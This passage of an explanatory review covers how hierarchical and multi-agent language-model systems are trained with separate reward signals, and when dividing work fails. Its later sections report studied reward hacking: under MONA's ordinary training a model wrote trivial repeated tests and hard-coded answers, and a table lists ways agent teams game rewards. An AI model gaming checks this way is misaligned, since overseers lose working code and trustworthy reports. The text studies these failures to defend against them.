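Suppose the system tries two plans twice each. Plan A succeeds once and fails once, and plan B fails both times. Plan A then averages 0.5, plan B averages 0, and the overall average is 0.25.

| Attempt | Result | Signal for the plan | Signal for the execution | One shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
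| Plan A, first | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Plan A, second | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Plan B, first | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Plan B, second | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

With one shared signal, the second attempt at plan A counts against the plan, even though A is the better plan. Both attempts at plan B count against their execution, although nothing in the results suggests that one was executed worse than the other. Separate signals reward plan A both times and neither reward nor penalize the execution of plan B.

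But with only two attempts, a plan that works half the time has a 25% chance of failing both, and then it looks no better than one that never works. Four attempts reduce that chance to about 6% but double the work.

Wu and Lu use "execution" to mean choosing how sub-agents will work on each subtask, which is narrower than writing the passages of an essay. Their orchestrator first divides the task into subtasks without knowing which sub-agents are available. It then receives a summary of how well the available sub-agents suit each subtask, and makes this choice. For example, one sub-agent could work alone, or several could debate the answer or review a first attempt. The execution signal trains this choice, while the sub-agents, six small language models, stay frozen.

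The full system also replaces $Q$ in the execution signal with $Qe^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is the number of calls to sub-agents and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A success therefore scores higher when it uses fewer calls, but a failure scores zero however few it uses. The plan's signal omits this penalty because dividing a task more finely is sometimes the right choice.

Wu and Lu tested the system on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, programming, planning and multi-step research questions. They also trained simpler versions to see what each part of the method added.

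| System | Average score | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best single sub-agent | 39.2 | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator without this training | 38.3 | 4.92 |
| Trained, both decisions made at once | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Trained, decisions made in two stages | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| With the summary of the sub-agents added | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| With separate learning signals added | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| With the penalty for calls added (full system) | 51.5 | 5.35 |
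| Full system's subtasks, each done by one sub-agent | 50.4 | 1.68 |

Separate signals added 2.3 points, more than the two-stage design and the summary combined. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The best competing system, which also had a trained orchestrator, averaged 49.1.

The last row suggests that the orchestrator mostly learned how to divide the work. When one well-matched sub-agent handled each subtask, the score fell by only about a point, while the number of calls fell by more than two-thirds. Without this training, dividing the work gave slightly worse results than using the best sub-agent alone, much as it did for DecompRL's untrained model.

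### Going back to change one decision

Wu and Lu's orchestrator makes all its decisions before the sub-agents start. In Yan and Lipton's essay, the high-level policy chooses as it goes, so a bad result could come from any of 12 choices. Zhang points out that we can't tell which choice caused it from records of finished runs unless they include different choices made from the same point.

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) creates such records. Its orchestrator sets a milestone, plans the subtasks needed to reach it, gives them to frozen sub-agents and uses the results to choose the next milestone. During training, the system returns to a randomly chosen milestone or plan, keeps everything before it, makes that decision again and reruns everything after it. For the essay, this would mean keeping the first four passages, choosing a different fifth argument and finishing the essay from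 there.

Some decisions end up with more reruns than others, so a plain success rate can mislead. One success in one attempt and four successes in four attempts are both 100%, but the second is much stronger evidence. For a decision with $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, Liu and colleagues use the reward

$$R = \Pr(\psi_1 > \psi_0), \qquad \psi_1 \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\ n-k+1), \qquad \psi_0 \sim \text{Beta}(1,\ n+1)$$

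Here $\psi_1$ is the decision's unknown success rate, and $\psi_0$ is the rate for an imaginary decision that failed in all $n$ attempts. The reward is the probability that the real decision has the higher success rate. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, four in four earn 0.996, and a decision that never succeeds earns 0.5. A second reward favours decisions that cost less than the alternatives from the same point, and a third favours plans that the sub-agents can carry out.

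With Qwen2.5-7B as both orchestrator and sub-agents, E3-ORCH beat its best competitor on all seven benchmarks. It did so again when GPT-5-mini replaced the sub-agents, and the margins ranged from 0.7 to 3.8 points. One competitor was Puppeteer, a 2025 system by Dang, Qian and colleagues that also trains a central orchestrator to direct other agents. With the Qwen sub-agents, E3-ORCH scored 70.2 on the household tasks in ALFWorld and 20.5 on the research questions in GAIA, while Puppeteer scored 61.2 and 14.3.

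Liu and colleagues also trained a version on ordinary, independent runs. Its average scores were 3.5 points lower in mathematics, 4.2 lower on interactive tasks and 4.2 lower on research questions, where the full system averaged only 14.2. No other change they tested reduced the scores as much. Removing the reward for low cost lowered the averages by at most 1.7 points but increased token use by 24% to 82%.

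Such comparisons are practical when a computer scores the results, as in all these experiments. With human readers they would be slow. Reading two essays written from each of two plans would take an hour, and the scores would only help to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of its execution. Tracing a fault to the fifth passage would mean rewriting that passage and everything after it, then having somebody read the essay again.

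### Separate signals inside one model

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these repeated runs by training a second network, called a *critic*, to predict the final result from the current situation. One language model both plans and acts. At each turn, it decides whether to keep its current sub-goal, writes a new one if necessary, and then takes an action. Each of these three decisions gets its own learning signal.

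Suppose the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, and the model chooses the sub-goal "find a cup". At that point the critic predicts a 40% chance of finishing the whole task. Several actions later the model has the cup and is ready to choose its next sub-goal, and the critic predicts 60%. Leaving out discounting and some later corrections, the signal for a sub-goal is

$$A^{\text{sub-goal}}_k = \tilde{r}_k + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

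where $\tilde{r}_k$ is any reward that arrived while the model pursued the sub-goal, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ are the situations at its start and end. No reward has arrived yet, so "find a cup" gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The same method gives each action its own signal. If the model opened an empty drawer along the way and the prediction dropped from 50% to 45%, that action gets −0.05, even though the sub-goal was a good one.

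The signal for keeping or changing the sub-goal is

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - p)\left(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}\right)$$

where $q$ is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, $p$ is the probability it gave to switching, and the last bracket is the predicted benefit of a new sub-goal. If switching would raise the chance of success by 0.2 and the model had given it a probability of 0.25, then switching earns +0.15 and staying earns −0.05.

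The last action under each sub-goal gets credit for the position it leaves the model in. In the essay, a road-repair passage that set up the argument about buses could get more credit than one that didn't. In Wu, Ouyang and colleagues' training on books, a summary got no such credit for helping the next one. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the critic's predictions are accurate, these training signals are right on average and the signals for actions are no noisier than those of flat training. But for essays, the critic would have to learn to predict the final verdict from a half-finished draft, which would require many essays that somebody had already scored.

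With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER completed 97.4% of the ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of those in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier method, GiGPO, managed 90.8% and 75.2%. To find out how much of the gain came from the learning signals, Peng and colleagues also gave the other methods the prompt that asks for sub-goals. These are the success rates on ALFWorld with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

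| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, a standard method that also uses a critic. Of the 27-point gap between them, 13 points came from the prompt and 14 from the separate signals. Asking for sub-goals hurt performance without training and hurt it slightly with GRPO, so the format isn't enough by itself.

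HiPER beat GiGPO with the same prompt by only 4.2 points, based on three training runs of each. GiGPO already gives feedback on individual steps by comparing attempts that passed through the same situation, so the two methods partly overlap. On tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, where separate sub-goals should be especially useful, GiGPO with that prompt scored 92.9% and HiPER 91.3%.

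### Does each part need its own policy?

HiPER shows that one set of weights can learn both to plan and to act when each decision has its own signal. E3-ORCH and HiPER both used Qwen2.5-7B on the same two benchmarks, so their results let us compare training only the orchestrator with training the model that acts.

| What the training changed | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only, with frozen sub-agents (E3-ORCH) | 70.2% | 62.7% |
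| One flat policy (PPO) | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| One policy that plans and acts (HiPER) | 97.4% | 83.3% |

A flat policy with ordinary training did better than a trained orchestrator with frozen sub-agents. The comparison is rough, because Peng and colleagues trained specifically for these tasks, while Liu and colleagues' orchestrator also trained on mathematics and research questions. The systems also used different prompts and tools. Still, the gap suggests that frozen sub-agents can hurt performance a lot when they are bad at the work. Freezing probably does less harm when they are already strong. With GPT-5-mini as the sub-agent, E3-ORCH reached 95.1% on ALFWorld and 89.4% on WebShop.

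Sharing weights between roles also worked well for summarising books, but for searching and writing it eventually fell behind using separate weights. DecompRL trains two separate policies in turn. Sharing therefore seems safest when the roles need similar skills, or when each role's contribution can be distinguished during training.

Older work on robots also gives reason to doubt that the policies themselves have to be hierarchical. Nachum, Tang and colleagues trained flat systems on a hierarchical system's experience. They also gave flat learners simpler ways of exploring, inspired by hierarchy, and these learners did about as well as the hierarchical systems.

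Those experiments were small by current standards, and hierarchy may become more useful with much more training. In *Scalable Option Learning* (2025), Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues trained hierarchical agents on tens of billions of frames of NetHack, a dungeon game that can last many thousands of moves. These agents clearly outperformed flat ones. But NetHack runs quickly and is scored automatically, so agents can train on far more feedback than any team of human readers could give.

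These results support separate learning signals more strongly than separate policies. In Wu and Lu's tests and in HiPER's, scores rose when each level got its own signal, even though the same model made the decisions at both levels. None of the papers includes a direct test, which would compare one shared model with several separate ones trained with the same signals and the same amount of computation.

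### What companies have disclosed

Zhang reviewed what companies had published up to 4 May 2026 and separated evidence about how they train teams of agents from evidence about how customers use them. Moonshot was the clearest case of a company that described training an orchestrator. Its K2.5 report gives the reward terms and the reasons for freezing the sub-agents, but Zhang notes that it omits too much about the data and optimisation for anyone to reproduce the training. For the next version, K2.6, Moonshot reported up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Those figures describe the scale at which the product can run and don't show that Moonshot trained it on runs of that length.

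The reward terms described above are those of K2.5. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and may have changed the terms for the newer model. *Kimi K3* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the main features of the later stages of training.

OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly described products. OpenAI presented Codex as a command centre for software agents that work in parallel. Anthropic documented how Claude Code's main agent hands work to sub-agents, and described a project in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions. Zhang found no public statement from either company on whether it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to coordinate. A model can work in a team without such training, because a developer can put the rules for dividing the work in its prompt and the surrounding software.

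Later evidence also mainly concerns how these systems are used. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Code's agent teams among the advanced systems that coordinate several agents. They cite a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory, and the prompt that produced it for OpenAI, and the user instructions for Claude Code for Anthropic. Neither source explains how the model learned to divide a task, or whether a sub-agent's work was ever rewarded separately.

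## When do good parts fail to make a good whole?

Suppose the fourth passage of the essay on closing a town centre to cars says shopkeepers needn't worry because hardly anyone drives there, and the ninth says the closure will make the air much cleaner. A reader could approve of either passage alone, but would see on reading both that they undermine each other. Yan and Lipton's regret theorem limits the loss in the total of the passage scores, so it does not protect against a fault that none of those scores reflects.

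Some of these faults arise because the task is hard to split, since much of its value depends on how the parts relate. Others arise in training, when policies learn to get high ratings from whoever judges each part, even if the whole gets worse.

### What lies between the parts

A theme can build up from details too small to matter in any one chapter, so a summary made in pieces can leave out a love affair. An argument can also depend on a later one. An early passage of the car essay might admit that closing the centre makes deliveries harder, because the tenth passage will propose a delivery period before 9 a.m. Someone who judges the early passage sees only a damaging admission, even after reading everything before it. The reader of the tenth passage may reward the proposal, but in Yan and Lipton's scheme the low-level policy gets no credit for the admission that set it up.

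In a program, one design decision can affect every function. Suppose the bank-statement program has to handle accounts in two currencies. If the function that reads the files converts the money, and the function that adds up each category converts it again, each function may look correct by itself, but the totals will be wrong.

### Crowd workers and a programming relay

Experiments with people give some idea of how much this matters. CrowdForge, a 2011 system, split complex jobs among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. In the main test, one worker outlined an article about New York City, several others each supplied one fact for a section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. The software then put the paragraphs in order without further editing.

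The researchers made five articles this way. On average, each took 36 small tasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, they paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen other workers rated each article out of 5 for its facts, language, structure and general appeal. The split articles averaged 4.01 and the single-author ones 3.75, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95.

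This task suited splitting, because a section on the city's history hardly affects one on its transport. The split articles were also longer, at 658 words against 393, and much of their advantage may have come from effort. Few people will research and write a whole article for $3, but many will look up one fact for a few cents. When the researchers wanted a table comparing family cars, no worker would make one alone, even for more than the $3.70 they paid a group. This reason for splitting work doesn't apply to language models.

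In CrowdForge, one poor outline spoiled the article that other workers built from it. CrowdForge also had more trouble with a harder task, turning a scientific paper about popularity in a music market into a news story. This took 262 worker contributions and cost about $100. Many of the opening paragraphs impressed a professional journalist, but none of the opening paragraphs or research descriptions mentioned that the study had found it very hard to predict which songs would become popular. Splitting the task may not have caused this omission, since the music paper's first author said that many reporters had missed the same point.

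The research organisation Ought tried a less favourable task in autumn 2018. It asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone who had not seen the puzzle. They started 40 puzzles and solved four.

The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and the organisers thought one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. But 15 of the puzzles had no more than five players, so some never got enough time. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, and the players might have improved with practice. The experiment shows that this way of working is hard for inexperienced people, but not how much worse it is than working alone.

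One player described spending an entire turn reading ten pages of notes. If catching up takes six minutes of a ten-minute turn, an hour of useful work requires 15 people and 150 minutes. The same player made the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end.

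Language models can read ten pages in seconds, so the policies in a split system would have less trouble catching up. But the people who judge the parts would be in much the same position as the relay players, with only a few minutes to understand someone else's half-finished work.

### Which tasks come apart cleanly

The difference between the city article and the puzzles can be described more exactly. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, draw a task as a graph, with a point for each step and a link wherever one step depends on another. Step $t$ depends on an earlier step $i$ if forgetting $i$ would make the action at $t$ clearly worse:

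$$Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, H_t \setminus x_i) < Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, H_t) - \delta$$

Here $Q_t$ is the expected return from action $a_t$, $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, $H_t$ is the record of earlier steps, $x_i$ is the step removed from that record, and $\delta$ is a threshold. A link is a *bridge* if cutting it would split the graph into two pieces. The paper's advice is to divide work only at bridges.

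Suppose the third argument of the car essay uses the repair costs from the second, and nothing else connects them. That link is a bridge, and the third writer needs only a short note of the costs. If the conclusion then weighs the second and third arguments against each other, the three passages form a loop, and cutting any one link leaves them connected. Bridges are common in an essay that lists separate reasons and rare in one whose arguments build on each other. But a graph of these links doesn't show how much information has to cross a bridge, and nobody knows its full shape until the task is finished.

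Yuan and colleagues' system, SAIGE, has to predict where the bridges will be. The table compares SAIGE with a single agent and three other ways of splitting the work, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Single agent | Three other split systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard jobs on the command line | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
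| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday office tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two programming tasks, SAIGE roughly matched the single agent, and the other split systems all did worse. On the other two tasks, splitting usually helped. GPT-5.6 Luna produced a similar pattern. The benefit for research reports may look larger than it is, because the score was the share of an expert's criteria that the report met, and a report can cover many points and still be disjointed.

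None of these agents were trained for their roles, but *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) reports a similar contrast when agents are trained. With a small model on school mathematics, separate agents needed fewer examples to learn than a single agent when the parts were independent questions. When one agent thought about a question and another solved it, the single agent consistently did better, because errors passed from one agent to the other. In PlanCraft, a strictly sequential planning task cited in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), every way of dividing the work lowered performance by 39% to 70%.

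### Sharing context and revising the draft

An obvious fix is to let every writer see the rest of the work. *MiroFlow* (2026) describes a case without that access, in which one agent drew a wrong conclusion from a low-resolution image and the next agent accepted it because it couldn't see the details. A single agent that kept the full record could go back and correct the mistake. The single-agent version scored higher on GAIA, whose questions mostly need one step after another, but the multi-agent version did better on two other tests.

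Several experiments have tested ways to share context. NSTAgent's running notes reduced contradictions in long stories, and showing both of Chacón Sartori's coding agents how the program stored its data narrowed the gap with a single writer. SAIGE lets each sub-agent look up earlier results when it needs them, but it also chooses where to split differently, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the lookups.

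Agents that can communicate can still coordinate poorly. The paired agents that Khatua and colleagues tested often sent messages that were vague or came too late to affect a decision, and left direct questions unanswered. Shared context can also make the parts too similar. The CrowdForge researchers warned that workers who see one another's answers may settle on the same ideas, which would be a drawback for a method like DecompRL that relies on variety.

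The other common response is to revise the assembled draft. CrowdForge tested this on outlines. Twenty workers each outlined an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then another 20 each combined the best elements of three of those outlines. Other workers, choosing between an original outline and a combined one, preferred the combined one 61% of the time. This is encouraging because poor outlines do so much damage, but an outline is short enough to revise in one sitting. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, a third agent fully repaired a divided program, though it may have had to rewrite much of the code.

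Revision makes human feedback harder, because a reader may need the entire essay to tell whether the reviser improved it. The reviser could limit the reading by pointing out the passages that conflict. To check the contradiction about how many people drive into the centre, a person would need to read only the fourth and ninth passages, or 600 words. A model would have to find the conflicting pairs first, because 12 passages make 66 pairs and a person would take 165 minutes to read them all, compared with 15 for the essay. This use of a reviser seems worth trying, but the experiments above don't test it with human judges.

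### Correct tests that were useless

Shared context and revision help if the policies are optimized to produce a good whole. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can optimize them for something else.

In their main experiment, a language model solved simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and an expected output, and then wrote the code. A second model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and measured the real quality of the code with tests withheld from the model.

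David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the experiment represents a situation in which the developer cannot independently check the answer and relies on the AI for part of the evaluation.

Ordinary training improved the code at first, but after about 500 steps the model was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. The code returned the list unchanged, so it passed every test without sorting anything. Later in training, the model often wrote code that returned a fixed answer. Each test was correct, so the judge of the tests had no grounds for marking it down.

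The rewards explain why this happened. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set both get full marks from the judge, but the code passes 70% of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Leaving out the small penalties, the totals are

$$0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1$$

Ordinary training uses the total reward to train both steps, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its own reward. The test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy to pass.

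With the same rewards and the same judge, the MONA model earned a lower total measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. For the sorting problem, its code sorted the list. MONA didn't reward the model for writing varied tests, so the variety presumably came from habits the model already had.

The experiment resembles the situation of a low-level policy in an essay. Each test is a part that somebody has approved, but the set is useless as a whole. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues' book project happened to follow MONA's rule, because no reward passed from one summary to another. Yan and Lipton's low-level policies follow the rule between passages, but their high-level policy learns from the total reward over the whole essay, so it could learn to choose early arguments that make it easier for later passages to score well.

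### What the restriction costs

In general, MONA replaces the sum of all future rewards with two terms for the current step:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \quad \longrightarrow \quad r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The first term on the right, $r^I_i$, is the immediate reward, and the second, $r^A_i$, is the approval of someone who predicts how useful the step will be later. In the essay, a reader would judge how much the second passage is likely to help the rest before the rest exists. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if these predictions were perfect. With human judges, MONA gives up good strategies whose value the judges can't foresee. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant.

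People may be poor at this kind of prediction. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people did barely better than chance at choosing the more helpful of two plans. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives a first indication of the harm imperfect approval might do. It used a small grid puzzle in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can exploit a loophole to get rewarded for two.

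| Training | Used the loophole | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

The last version stayed honest but mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might recover much of the lost performance.

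Letting the judge see how things turn out, as *RLHS* does for chatbots that give advice, can stop a policy from raising false hopes, but it also lets the policy gain from steering the outcome in ways the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in another experiment. They let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the first step, and the gaming returned. The same risk applies to methods like HiPER and E3-ORCH, which use the final result to reward earlier decisions. The risk is probably worth taking if a computer can check that result reliably, but it is harder to justify when the final score is a hurried reader's opinion.

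MONA also can't prevent gaming within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Yan and Lipton use passages of 300 words for a similar reason. Farquhar's group did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually notice gaming and correct the reward.

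### How teams of agents game their rewards

Zhang lists five ways in which teams of language models exploit their rewards. Published work reports all five, and directly measures at least two.

| What the agents do | The reward they exploit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Create sub-agents with no useful work | A bonus for working in parallel | Reward finished subtasks and count the slowest agent's steps |
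| Contribute little and share the credit | One score for the whole team | Estimate what each agent added |
| Write longer messages | A score for each message | Reward settling the question, not length |
| Make needless calls to tools | A reward for each successful call | Make the reward depend on the final result |
| Drift along with an AI judge from the same model family | The judge's verdict | Test the judge separately, or train it against a formal proof checker |

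Several of these probably have equivalents in essays. A low-level policy whose reader likes evidence might add three figures where one is enough, and a high-level policy might choose 12 arguments when the subject supports only seven.

Zhang's remedy for needless tool calls makes the reward for a part depend on the final result, whereas MONA rewards each step only by the approval that step receives. Zhang's approach works well when the result is hard to fake, and MONA's is safer when a person can judge the step better than the result.

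Adding more rewards for the parts gives the policies more to learn from but also more to exploit. If a team's reward combines scores for the final result, the reasoning, the tool calls and a judge's opinion, the policies can exploit all four, and only the first can be checked against a ground truth. Zhang suspects that this is why methods with many detailed rewards often report smaller gains than simpler methods. The methods used different tasks and baselines, so this is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving an essay a dozen or more separate judgements.

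### Occasional verdicts on the whole

A developer could keep the short judgements for training and also have people read a sample of complete essays. This would find common faults without much extra work. If 5% of essays contradict themselves and readers always notice, people reading 100 complete essays would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that does. The reading would take 25 hours, a small addition to the hundreds of hours needed to compare passages.

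Deciding how to use the verdicts is harder. Making them part of the reward encourages coherence, but it also gives the policies that produce the early parts an incentive to influence the later judgement. Using the verdicts only to find faults, and then changing the sub-goals or the instructions to readers, reduces that incentive. But this depends on readers noticing the faults, and Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where they don't.

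StructPO comes closest to testing this reply. It performed nearly as well without its reward for the whole text, but its introductions were too short and uniform to show how often people would need to read a complete essay to keep 12 separately trained passages consistent.

Splitting work into visible parts can also make errors easier to trace. The useless tests would have been obvious to anyone who looked at all ten together, and E3-ORCH's reruns show that a system can measure the effect of changing one decision when a computer scores the results. But seeing the parts didn't help the 41 relay players find one wrong line. When two parts conflict, it is even harder to tell which one is at fault. If the fourth and ninth passages of the car essay disagree, a reader can see the conflict without knowing which passage to correct. The reader has to check how many people actually drive into the centre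 before either policy can learn from the mistake.
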